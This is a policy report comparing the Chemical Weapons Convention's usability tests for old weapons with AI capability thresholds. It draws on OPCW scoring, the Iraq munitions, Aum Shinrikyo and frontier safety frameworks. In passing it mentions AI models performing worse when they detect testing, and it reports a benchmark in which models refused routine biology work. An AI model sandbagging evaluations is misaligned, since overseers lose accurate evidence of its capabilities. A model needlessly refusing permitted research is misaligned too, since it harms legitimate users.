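The Chemical Weapons Convention classes weapons made before 1925 as "old" by date alone. Weapons made between 1925 and 1946 are old only if they have "deteriorated to such extent that they can no longer be used as chemical weapons". Newer weapons do not count as old, whatever their condition. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the duties for old weapons.

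| Made | Condition | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1925 | Any | Report it and dispose of it as toxic waste under national law |
| 1925–1946 | No longer usable | Declare and destroy it, though the treaty's Executive Council may relax the deadline and the order of destruction |
| 1925–1946 | Still usable | Meet the full duties of a state that possesses chemical weapons |
| After 1946 | Any | Meet the full duties |

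Decay therefore reduces the duties but never removes them. The full duties are much heavier, partly because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have to watch the destruction continuously. In 2000, the OPCW's 65 inspections at destruction plants took 10,266 inspector-days, or about 158 each, while its nine inspections of old weapons took 237, or about 26 each (OPCW, 2001).

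The date rule is easy to apply, since an inspector can often date a shell from its design and markings. But it also misclassifies some shells, because one from 1918 that stayed dry might still work and one from 1944 might be mostly rust. The treaty allows the first kind of error, presumably because nobody expects a modern army to rearm with shells from the First World War.

Under the treaty, governments need not declare old chemical weapons that were buried before 1977 and remain buried, or that were dumped at sea before 1985. The duties begin when someone digs the weapons up or they wash ashore. This exempts a large number of weapons while they are out of reach.

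### Scoring a rusty shell

The treaty requires members to approve guidelines on usability but contains no criteria. The OPCW's staff, the Secretariat, drafted some after two and a half years of inspections. OPCW's *Proposed Verification Measures for Old Chemical Weapons Produced Between 1925 and 1946* (2000) defines a usable weapon as one that could be fired or dropped at a target with "a reasonable likelihood of functioning as designed". Like the AI frameworks, it doesn't say what likelihood is reasonable, but it proposes that inspectors judge usability by scoring visible damage from 1 to 5.

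| Score | Corrosion | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Not needed |
| 2 | Light to moderate | Easy |
| 3 | Moderate, over roughly half the body | Slow and difficult |
| 4 | Heavy, with deep pitting | Possible but unlikely |
| 5 | Severe | Impossible |

The inspector scores each part of the weapon and takes the average. The weapon is unusable if the average is above 2.0 or if any part scores 5. Parts that are easy to replace can score no worse than 3, and a leak scores 3.

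The examples below apply the corrosion form to three invented artillery shells. The fuze well is the socket that holds the fuze, and the rotating band is a ring of soft metal that grips the inside of the gun barrel and makes the shell spin.

| Part | Shell A | Shell B | Shell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuze well | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Body | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rotating band | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Filling plugs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
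| Fuze adapter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leakage | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Result | Usable | Unusable | Unusable |

The one-point difference between shells A and B for the condition of the body determines which set of duties applies. Shell C has the best average but is unusable because its body could not survive being fired. A shell that leaked but was otherwise perfect would average 1.33 and count as usable. The OPCW reasons that a leak may be easy to repair, and that an army's safety rules against firing a leaking shell do not make firing one technically impossible.

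The draft has separate forms for corrosion, dents and missing parts, but it does not make clear whether inspectors should average each form separately or combine all three, which could change the result. If Shell B had no dents or missing parts, it would score 1 for everything on those two forms except the leak, which the form for dents counts again. Its average over all 15 scores would be 1.6, and it would be classed as usable, although its body is so corroded that repair is unlikely. An average can hide one crippling fault among many sound parts, and the rule about a single 5 catches only the worst faults. Averaging an AI model's scores on the separate steps of an attack would create the same problem.

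Whether a shell counts as usable depends largely on how hard it would be to repair. It still counts as usable if the repair is easy, but not if the repair is slow and difficult. The inspectors are therefore measuring what this report calls recoverability, as well as present condition. They also keep the scores of unusable weapons, because those scored 3 or 4 have some chance of being repaired, unlike those scored 5. A site with many unusable weapons that are relatively easy to repair may get extra inspections.

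The test also assumes that the owner can find any missing parts and a gun to fire the shell. Inspectors cannot check whether a country has spare fuzes in a warehouse, so a missing fuze adapter counts less against a shell's usability than a ruined body does. Under this test, a country that scrapped its last suitable gun in 1950 could still possess a usable shell. The test is stricter than nominal possession, because the shell has to be in working order, but looser than present usability, because the army need not be able to fire it. AI evaluators take a similar approach when they give a model expert-built tools and switch off its safeguards.

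Some shells that the draft treats as unusable are of no use to an army but could still easily kill a farmer. A shell counts as unusable if it was fired but failed to explode and still has its fuze in place, because moving it could set it off. Shells known to contain picric acid, an explosive that can form sensitive crystals as it ages, also count as unusable.

### Poison outside the shell

The draft has a separate rule for poison, or "agent", drained from a weapon or stored in bulk. The agent counts as unusable if it makes up 5 per cent or less of the contents by weight. While the agent is still inside a shell, only the shell's condition matters. A rusted-out shell full of nearly pure mustard agent therefore counts as unusable, but the same liquid could count as a usable chemical weapon once somebody pours it into a drum.

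Without an exception in the draft, governments that dismantled old shells to destroy them would keep creating what counted as usable chemical weapons. The draft therefore lets a destruction site hold stronger agent if the total stays below 300 kilograms or the amount the site can destroy in two weeks, whichever is lower. The limit would be 80 kilograms for a site that can destroy 40 kilograms a week, and 300 kilograms for one that can destroy 500.

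Concentration alone is a rough guide to danger. A 100-kilogram drum at 4 per cent counts as unusable even though it contains 4 kilograms of agent, while a 1-kilogram flask at 6 per cent is over the limit with only 60 grams.

Member states could not agree on how far a bulk chemical must decay before it is unusable, or how small a quantity must be before it poses no risk of use. They had also argued over whether "deteriorated" referred to the agent, the shell or both. Without agreed guidelines, the OPCW could not close 16 inspection reports on old weapons or its files on 11 inspections of weapons abandoned in China. It decided to use the draft guidelines provisionally. The guidelines were still listed as unfinished business in February 2001, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2001).

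States kept destroying old weapons in the meantime. Canada, Japan and Slovenia had destroyed all the old weapons they had declared by the end of 2000, although at some sites elsewhere people were finding shells faster than the government could destroy them. By the end of 2024, OPCW (2025) reports, 19 states had declared 157,445 old weapons and destroyed about 78 per cent of them, leaving roughly 35,000. These figures combine weapons from before 1925 with later ones, so they don't show how many qualified because of their condition. States could destroy most of the weapons without settling exactly what "unusable" meant, because the treaty required them to destroy both usable and unusable ones.

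### Two weapons that still worked

OPCW's *Detailed Verification Measures for the Application of Usability Criteria for Chemical Weapons* (2000) describes the first months of the test. Inspectors used it at four sites and usually had time to score only one or two weapons of each type. If 2 per cent of the shells in a pile were usable, two picked at random would include a usable one about 4 per cent of the time. The inspectors improved those odds by looking for the weapons in the best condition.

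In October 2000, a team scored a group of weapons dating from 1925 to 1946, then watched a member state destroy them. Several had been sealed in protective containers, and for safety reasons nobody had inspected these before. Headquarters staff later reviewed the scores and found that two of the weapons had been usable. As of December, no other weapons from that period had been found usable.

Under a literal reading of the treaty's definition, the unnamed state had possessed chemical weapons and owed the full duties of a possessor. The OPCW accepted that reading but thought the consequence absurd. It argued that the treaty's drafters had not meant to impose those duties on a country because one or two weapons more than 50 years old might still work, and that the extra cost could delay the weapons' destruction.

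The OPCW's solution was to delay the full duties until a second team of specialists confirms that the weapon is usable. If a weapon is judged usable in the first test, the state gets a letter, and the second team comes within 120 days to check the result. In the meantime, the state may continue destroying the weapon as long as it gives notice and keeps a record. A state that acts promptly can therefore avoid the full duties, and the weapon is gone sooner than it would be after a legal dispute over its status.

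This works because destroying a shell removes the whole problem, and because the OPCW was dealing with governments that had reported the weapons themselves and wanted to get rid of them. The same approach would be riskier with an owner who hoped to keep the weapon.

### The shells found in Iraq

The most public argument about decayed chemical weapons was over munitions found in Iraq. In June 2006 two Republican members of Congress, Senator Rick Santorum and Representative Peter Hoekstra, released a declassified summary by the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center. It reported that since 2003 coalition forces in Iraq had recovered about 500 munitions containing degraded mustard or sarin. Mustard burns the skin, eyes and lungs, and sarin is a nerve agent that can stop a person breathing. Santorum announced that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The claim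 that Iraq had such weapons had been the main public justification for the invasion.

A week later the centre's commander told the House Armed Services Committee that the munitions were weapons of mass destruction and chemical weapons as the Convention defines them, but were too corroded to use as designed. Lieutenant General Michael Maples, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, warned that terrorists could remove the agent and repackage it.

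The commander was right about the treaty. Iraq had made the munitions in the 1980s, decades too late for them to count as old weapons, so their corrosion made no legal difference. Iraq joined the Convention in 2009 and declared what remained of its chemical weapons. The OPCW lists Iraq among the eight states that have declared chemical weapons, but leaves the Iraqi remnants out of the total tonnage.

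The case for the invasion had concerned a larger and more recent stockpile. A US intelligence estimate from October 2002 judged that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agent and perhaps as much as 500, much of it made in the previous year. None of the agent in the 500 munitions was recent. Even if each had held 6 kilograms, a high figure for an artillery shell, they would have contained 3 tonnes in total, or 3 per cent of the lower estimate.

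The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion, had concluded in 2004 that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical munitions. The group had already found a few old shells and expected people to find more, so the 500 munitions did not contradict its findings.

People also disagreed about how harmful the contents still were. The commander testified that the agent was toxic at any concentration above zero. David Kay, who had led the Iraq Survey Group until early 2004, said the old sarin was by then less toxic than most of what Americans keep under the kitchen sink.

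Later reporting supported the warnings more than the reassurance. In October 2014 the New York Times reported that American and Iraqi forces had found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011. It identified 17 American service members and seven Iraqi police officers who had been exposed to or injured by mustard or nerve agents. Some had been moving or blowing up shells that they had not recognised as chemical. The Pentagon later acknowledged that more than 600 service members had reported possible exposure. In 2015 the newspaper reported that the CIA had bought at least 400 old Iraqi rockets from a seller in Iraq, and that the sarin in some of them was up to 13 per cent pure. The OPCW's draft would have classed agent of that purity, once drained, as still usable.

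These reports do not show that the pre-war claim was true. Even 5,000 full munitions at 6 kilograms each would have held only 30 tonnes, and many were empty or had leaked. Nearly all dated from before 1991. But the reports are strong evidence that shells too corroded to fire can still be dangerous. Most of the injuries happened because soldiers handled the shells, and corrosion made this more likely by hiding what the shells were.

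Deciding what to do with Iraq's shells was therefore easier than agreeing on what to call them. They had to be destroyed carefully whether or not anyone could fire them, and soldiers needed to know that the shells might contain poison. For judging whether Iraq had been rebuilding its arsenal, the shells' age mattered far more than their number.

### What counts as mass destruction?

The argument over Iraq lasted partly because the term "weapons of mass destruction" covered both a rusty chemical shell and a hydrogen bomb. The standard definition, written by a United Nations commission in 1948, lists atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. It defines the listed weapons by type, so a single leaking chemical shell qualifies, just as a thousand new ones would.

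The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued in 1998 that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" should be dropped because it groups together weapons that are not equally dangerous. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city, and there is almost no defence against it. Chemical weapons usually have to be used in large quantities, in suitable weather, against people without masks. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, around 1 per cent of the military dead, although armies used it on an industrial scale. Biological weapons vary even more. Some agents do not spread between people, while others could cause a pandemic.

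US criminal law defines "weapon of mass destruction" even more broadly, to include ordinary bombs and grenades. In 2015 a jury convicted one of the Boston Marathon bombers of using a weapon of mass destruction, a bomb made from a pressure cooker. The bombing killed three people and injured hundreds, but nobody would have invaded a country to find a stock of such bombs.

A broad category is worth keeping for some purposes. The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbade the use of chemical and bacteriological agents in war, and *Chemical weapons*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the widespread abhorrence behind the ban. A ban on every chemical weapon is easier to defend than one that exempts small, weak or badly made ones, because nobody can claim that a particular shell is exempt. The category is much less useful for measuring danger, because someone who learns only that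 a country has "weapons of mass destruction" cannot tell whether they call for disposal or a military response.

AI frameworks share some of this problem when they group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. OpenAI uses a single threshold for biological and chemical threats, though its high bar for severe harm excludes some less dangerous cases. Amazon's study of attack plans reported each type separately, and only the radiological plans improved materially with the model's help, which a single average would have hidden.

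### Aum Shinrikyo's sarin and anthrax

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried both chemical and biological weapons, and its record suggests that neither possession nor quality alone should decide whether a capability counts. The group had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In June 1994 it released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people.

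On 20 March 1995 five members of Aum Shinrikyo carried plastic bags of sarin onto Tokyo underground trains and pierced the bags with sharpened umbrella tips. The group had made the sarin in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the liquid was only about 30 per cent pure. Thirteen people died, about 50 were seriously injured and more than 5,000 went to hospital.

This was a bad weapon by professional standards, because the agent was weak and a punctured bag is a poor way to spread it. A rule that counted only military-grade sarin in a working munition would not have covered the attack, because there was no munition. The agent was well above the OPCW's 5 per cent limit for agent outside a shell, so that limit would have covered it. Maples cited the same example in 2006 when he argued that the agent in Iraq's corroded shells could still be dangerous in other containers.

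Whether the Tokyo attack meets a harm threshold also depends on the definition. It probably caused slightly more than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's AI law, but far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Aum's anthrax attack, by contrast, is not known to have made anyone ill. In the summer of 1993, members sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of the group's building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists who later examined a stored sample found that the bacteria matched a strain used in animal vaccines, which lacks genes that anthrax needs to cause serious disease. The liquid also contained few spores, and the sprayer kept clogging.

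Under nominal possession, the group had a biological weapon, since it had anthrax and a machine for spraying it. In practice the weapon was close to harmless. More attempts would hardly have helped, and a better sprayer would not have fixed the problem, because every batch grown from that strain would have had the same defect. This is an extreme case of the repeated failures discussed earlier. The group needed a different strain, so the danger of its programme depended on how easily it could have obtained one.

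An observer who knew only that the attack had failed could have misjudged the group behind it, which killed people with sarin the following year. The failure was good evidence about one strain of bacteria, weaker evidence about the group's skill in biology, and almost no evidence about its skill in chemistry or its willingness to kill. It would be a similar mistake to infer from one failed method of attack that the people using an AI model had no other method.

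Aum's attack also shows why a threat model needs to include the user. The same impure sarin would have been nearly useless to an army facing soldiers with gas masks, but it killed people on crowded trains. A usability test designed for the battlefield could therefore misjudge the terrorism risk even if inspectors applied it correctly to every item.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The steel in a sarin shell rusts and the sarin breaks down, so an unusable shell will still be unusable in ten years if nobody repairs it. A model's weights don't decay, and people may find better methods of using them, so a model that is unusable now may become usable later.

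Copying makes an even larger difference. If making a corroded shell work again cost $10,000, repairing 500 shells would cost $5 million, and the owner could fire each of them once. With an open-weight model, thousands of people can use a single repair as often as they like. The OPCW could reasonably treat two usable shells as a minor problem because there were only two. A downloadable model can be copied without limit, so a rule like the one allowing 300 kilograms at a destruction site would make little sense for it.

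Nobody can make any more shells from the 1930s, so the class of old weapons shrinks as governments destroy what they find. A similar exemption for AI models released before a certain date would be less stable. Someone could take an exempt model, train it for another month and produce something much more capable that still looked like the old one. The OPCW's draft addresses a similar risk with shells by allowing further inspections to check that nobody has altered the declared weapons or removed them from the site, except to destroy them. Inspectors could make similar checks at a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but they could not visit everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

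Inspectors also could not confirm that such a model was gone, because even if they watched a company delete one copy, others could still exist elsewhere. When they watched those two shells being destroyed, they knew that nobody would ever fire them.

Shells are also easier to inspect than AI models. Inspecting a shell doesn't change its condition, but an AI model may perform worse because it has detected that it is being tested. The OPCW's inspectors could see most of what they needed to score, whereas an AI evaluator has to search for a capability and may miss it through lack of skill or time.

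Mistakes also have different consequences for chemical weapons and AI models. A gas shell has no peaceful use, so if inspectors wrongly class a harmless one as usable, the main loss is the expense of extra inspections and paperwork. The Convention can require the destruction of weapons that no longer work because their owners lose nothing of value, but an AI developer who applied the same rule to every weak or outdated capability would have to withdraw models that people rely on.

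## Which rule should a framework use?

A broad rule works for the Chemical Weapons Convention because the owner of a useless shell loses little by destroying it. For AI, a broad rule could restrict models that millions of people rely on, but a narrow one could leave a dangerous model unguarded until somebody uses it.

### The case for counting only usable capabilities

A threshold that covers harmless capabilities loses credibility, as Anthropic found in April 2026. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" gave the "significant help" described in its threshold for new weapons, if the wording was read very literally. It said this reading did not match the risks its policy was about and that it would probably revise the text. By July, the threshold depended instead on whether a model could functionally substitute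 for rare specialists.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter had a similar worry about the AI Act's compute threshold. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the duties for about 5 to 15 companies and warn that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Officials who must read hundreds of reports will probably read each one less carefully.

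A framework can count degraded capabilities without imposing heavy duties on developers. The weapons treaty kept rusty shells in the category but relaxed what governments had to do about them. A developer also loses credibility when it narrows a threshold that its models have already crossed, even if the new wording is better.

Broad thresholds can also waste effort. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies which set capability thresholds without estimating risk may guard more heavily against one danger than against a worse one. Estimates in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the mismatch. But these estimates are still unreliable, and a framework that depends on them may replace that error with one that is harder to notice.

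Refusals also hinder beneficial uses. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on routine biology tasks and on disguised threats. The models refused a significant share of the routine work, yet leading models missed many of the threats. Refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology, so a harmless task with a suspicious keyword could be refused while a hazard hidden in a protein file got through. Refusal rates also varied widely between companies, which suggests that they disagree about how much research is worth giving up for safety. These results are partly an argument for better safeguards, since a filter that could assess the biology would block less legitimate research under any threshold.

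Finally, a broad category can hide a change in danger. If ten models in a row cross a threshold without being much use to an attacker, people will pay little attention when an eleventh crosses it, even if that one is useful. Anterola and colleagues address this by proposing several thresholds for cyberattacks. They cite an AI system that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. That would cross their threshold for discovering flaws but not their higher one for breaking into a hardened target unaided. With separate thresholds, a framework can record the early capability and still mark the later one as new.

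### The case for counting whatever a model has shown

It is easier to verify that a model succeeded at a task than to verify a claim about how usable the capability is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a successful test proves a model can do at least that much, but a failed test doesn't establish a limit. In one early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

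Usability also depends on facts about attackers, which are hard to establish. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse those models. In the comments on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 post about AI "red lines", one person says the equipment for making chemical weapons costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Another replies that Aum Shinrikyo spent $30 million on its plant, and that a small budget would produce enough for an assassination at most. They disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind, and a threshold could resolve that by naming the task.

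Even a "shown once" rule needs conditions. The lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose is a complete run of The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, within a fixed amount of computing and a preset number of trials. They count any success rate above zero because a specific figure, such as 5 per cent, would be harder to defend. To prevent one lucky run from meeting the threshold, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent.

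That may be acceptable for an alarm, but the result then depends heavily on the number of trials. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent has only about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, so a developer that would rather not find a capability can make finding it less likely by running fewer trials.

Supporters of a broad rule also worry about commercial pressure. Koessler and colleagues think companies have strong incentives to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. If the acceptable level is fixed in advance, the incentive is to lower the estimate instead. A commenter on the "red lines" post gives a possible example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. By the commenter's account, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level employee within three months. Eleven said no, and Anthropic followed up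 only with the five who had said yes or probably. Checking only those answers could lower the number of staff who said yes or probably but could not raise it, although the five may well have misunderstood the question.

Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 to show what a firm commitment can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs by the company's count, and OpenAI classed it as High and applied extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. Anthropic still held Mythos back for about four months, which shows that a company can be cautious without a threshold, but nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

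A broad threshold doesn't prevent excuses if the developer that wrote it considers it too broad. Anthropic could easily dismiss the literal reading of its weapons threshold because few people thought that every model that reading covered was dangerous. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* describes the result as an argument about definitions that starts after companies have released the models. Its author adds in the comments that each time people draw a line and then ignore it, they weaken the next one.

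The remaining argument for a broad rule, that it leaves time to prepare, is a reason to build safeguards early, which is a separate decision from applying them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards against severe weapons and cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time, and capabilities can improve quickly, as when OpenAI's models mastered the Zero Energy network within one generation.

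### Early warnings and safety margins

Several frameworks start that preparation at a lower threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* gave its early-warning tests an "alert threshold" to flag models that might be nearing a critical level. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear sooner. Under that version, a model that reaches one of these levels gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. METR offers smaller developers a template policy with separate "pre-hazard" and "hazardous" thresholds.

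*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) goes further and proposes replacing each company's loosely worded thresholds with a standard list of precursor capabilities, the skills that make up a dangerous ability. For a network attack, these might include finding passwords and moving from one machine to another.

The right distance between the alert and the danger depends on how fast models improve. Suppose an attack becomes dangerous when models can complete tasks that take a human H hours. If safeguards take L months to build, the developer tests every I months and the time horizon doubles every D months, the alert should sound at

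H / 2^((L + I)/D)

For a 20-hour attack, six months of building, tests every three months and a doubling time of four months, this gives an alert threshold of about 4.2 hours. If attackers with better tools could double the horizon, the threshold should be 2.1 hours.

The EU code requires a safety margin for much the same reasons. Companies must allow for improvements made after testing, tests that understate a model's ability, and safeguards that people get around. They must also estimate when they will reach the next risk tier, and must usually update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. At the rate above, time horizons would nearly triple in six months.

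*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a larger margin, especially for open-weight models. The threshold would be well below the level of human experts, for example halfway to it. Experts averaged 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, so halfway would be 11 per cent. The leading models of 2026 score at least five times that, so this threshold could no longer distinguish between them.

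The same paper more usefully suggests that a developer can compare the threshold with either its best estimate of uplift or the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the threshold were a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory. When Active Site's researchers pooled all the tasks in their trial, their best estimate was that models made success 1.4 times as likely, which is below that threshold, but the upper end of the range was 2.62, which is above it. The paper recommends a larger study when the interval includes the threshold, which is better than treating a small, inconclusive trial as reassuring.

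Margins work best when progress is gradual. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap between a warning sign and a dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, or that both may appear together. New supporting software can suddenly narrow or close that gap, as GPT-4 Turbo's scores show. A developer should therefore repeat its tests when that software improves, even if the model has not changed.

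### Weighing the two errors

No margin removes the need to decide how much doubt is too much. Let p be the probability that a capability is usable, C1 the cost of needless safeguards, and C2 the cost of missing safeguards when the capability is usable. Applying the safeguards has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C1, and omitting them has one of p × C2. The safeguards are therefore the cheaper choice when

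p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a set of classifiers costs $20 million. If the capability is usable, it will do $4 billion of harm without them and half that with them. Omitting them would then allow an extra $2 billion of harm but save $20 million, so C2 is $1.98 billion. That is 99 times C1, so the cut-off is 1 per cent.

This percentage measures the evaluator's confidence, not the model's success rate. An evaluator who knows that a model succeeds in exactly 3 per cent of runs could still be 90 per cent confident that a gang could use it, because the gang can retry.

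The cut-off also depends on what the framework requires the developer to do. Suppose the developer could prevent the other $2 billion of harm by withholding the model, at a further cost of $500 million. Withholding is then justified only if the chance that the capability is usable is above 25 per cent. If the evaluator puts that chance at 5 per cent, the developer should install the classifiers and release the model. A framework with only one response would be too strict or too lax for some models.

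### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows C2 precisely. If it is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times C1, its average is 505 times C1 and the cut-off is about 0.2 per cent. A developer that instead used a middle figure of 100 times C1 would set the cut-off at 1 per cent, which is about five times too high. Uncertainty about the size of a disaster is usually a reason for more caution, because the worst cases raise the average most.

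Developers also make this decision many times. Suppose there is a 0.9 per cent chance that each of 100 models has a usable dangerous capability. All fall below the 1 per cent cut-off, so their developers omit the safeguards. If the chances are independent, there is about a 60 per cent probability that at least one model has such a capability. Omitting the safeguards still satisfies the formula, because 100 sets would cost slightly more than the harm they are expected to prevent. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for thefts, which a society can absorb, but not for a pandemic.

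Repeated false alarms may also make people less likely to respond properly to later alarms. When the probability is just above the cut-off, about 99 alarms in 100 are false. A developer can reduce this risk by gathering more evidence before acting, unless it is about to publish the weights, which it cannot undo.

The costs also fall on different people. If the developer in the example would bear only a hundredth of the harm, the classifiers would save it at most $20 million, which is what they cost, so the developer itself would break even only if the capability were certain to be usable. A biologist whose work the classifiers block bears part of C1 but has no say in the decision. Adding these costs together does not settle whether it is fair to impose them.

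The developer should therefore not be the only one to estimate p and C2. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. A company could also ask different people about each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the total.

### Four rules and four models

The table compares four rules that a framework could adopt.

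| Rule | A capability counts if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shown once | The model has succeeded at least once in a test | Includes capabilities that nobody could use |
| Usable now | The expected actor can succeed with the skill, money and tools they have | Misses capabilities that are easy to restore |
| Usable soon | That actor could make it work within a stated time and budget | Requires a forecast of what the actor could achieve |
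| Graded duties | It has been shown at all, but duties grow as it becomes more usable | Lets developers argue for a lower grade |

Suppose the expected actor is a small group with $100,000 and six months, and four hypothetical models each have one of the shortfalls described at the start of the report.

- Wren is unreliable. It takes over an up-to-date company network in one run out of 40. A run costs $50, software confirms each success, and defenders rarely notice the failures.
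- Curlew is hard to use. Experienced virologists can finish a harmless simulation of making a dangerous virus with its help. Thirty pairs of biology graduates with no laboratory experience tried for six months, with $100,000 per pair, and all failed.
- Dunlin is degraded. Its developer trained out its hacking skill and plans to publish the weights, but a test team with ordinary programming skills restored the skill in two weeks for $3,000.
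- Rook is outdated. It always breaks into one program through a flaw that the maker fixed two years ago. All the targets in the threat model have installed the fix, and teaching Rook to find new flaws would cost $10 million.

| Model | Shown once | Usable now | Usable soon | Graded duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | Counts | Counts | Counts | Full safeguards |
| Curlew | Counts | Does not count | Unresolved | Screen biology questions and run a larger trial |
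| Dunlin | Counts | Does not count | Counts | Full safeguards, and keep the weights private |
| Rook | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Record the result and test again later |

Wren counts under each of these rules because the group can expect to succeed after spending about $2,000. A rule requiring success in most runs would have excluded it.

The Dunlin case is the best argument against the "usable now" rule, because the group cannot use the hacking skill on the day of release but can two weeks later, when the developer can no longer recall the model. The best argument against "shown once" is the Rook case, where full safeguards would cost money and protect none of the expected targets.

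Whether Curlew counts depends on who has the burden of proof. If someone must show that the group could succeed, Curlew does not count. But thirty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent, so if the developer must rule out a rate of 5 per cent, it has not yet done that.

"Usable soon" therefore seems the best trigger for expensive safeguards. "Shown once" is a good trigger for lighter duties, such as reporting the result and testing further, because it is easy to verify and a false alarm does little harm. A framework can combine the two with graded duties. Koessler and colleagues describe a precedent in Britain's nuclear industry, where a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further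 would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics call this standard vague, and an AI developer could exploit the same vagueness, so each grade needs its own test and list of duties.

### A threshold in one sentence

A threshold based on "usable soon" must describe the actor in some detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) already does this for outsiders who might steal a model. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target.

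A threshold for network attacks by less skilled people might read:

> The safeguards apply unless tests show, with 95 per cent confidence, that this model would raise the share of teams that can take over an up-to-date company network by less than 5 percentage points, compared with the tools publicly available on 1 January 2024. Each team has three programmers without security training and is limited to 200 attempts, six months and $100,000, including the cost of retraining the model. We will review this threshold by 1 June 2027, and it stays in force until we replace it.

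Wren and Dunlin would cross this threshold, but Rook would not. The threshold would need a separate sentence on biology to address Curlew. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer could game every term.

| Term | How a developer could game it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Recruit the least able people who fit the description | An outside body recruits the teams |
| Task | Build a test network that is harder to attack than real ones | The outside body chooses the network |
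| Success rate | Run several small trials and publish the most reassuring | Register every trial and its size in advance |
| Number of attempts | Stop each attempt early | Fix the computing allowed per attempt |
| Budget | Charge the teams inflated prices | Use market prices on the day of the test |
| Baseline | Coach the comparison group so that the model seems to add less | Give both groups the same training |
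| Review date | Use the review to loosen the threshold for a model that has just failed | Apply changes only to models not yet trained |

The limit on computing for each attempt is easy to overlook. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their progress by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Two developers could both allow 200 attempts and get very different results if one allowed only a tenth as much computing per attempt as the other.

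The confidence requirement makes the test expensive. If no team could succeed with 2024 tools, the developer would need about 60 teams to try with the model and all fail. At $100,000 per team, that is up to $6 million before the cost of running the trial.

Most models would not need such a trial. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes cheaper checks that can come first. A developer can compare a new model with one it has already cleared, then check whether the new model removes an obstacle that experts consider essential, such as a lack of laboratory skill. Only a model that these checks cannot clear would need the full trial. The developer could also skip the trial and apply the safeguards, which would make sense whenever they cost less.

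Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 penalises companies for failing to follow their own frameworks, but not for falling short of a common minimum. A company that is bound only by its own threshold and dislikes the result can therefore loosen the threshold for future models, even if it follows every protection in the table. To prevent that, a regulator would have to set the minimum and have the power to inspect the tests.
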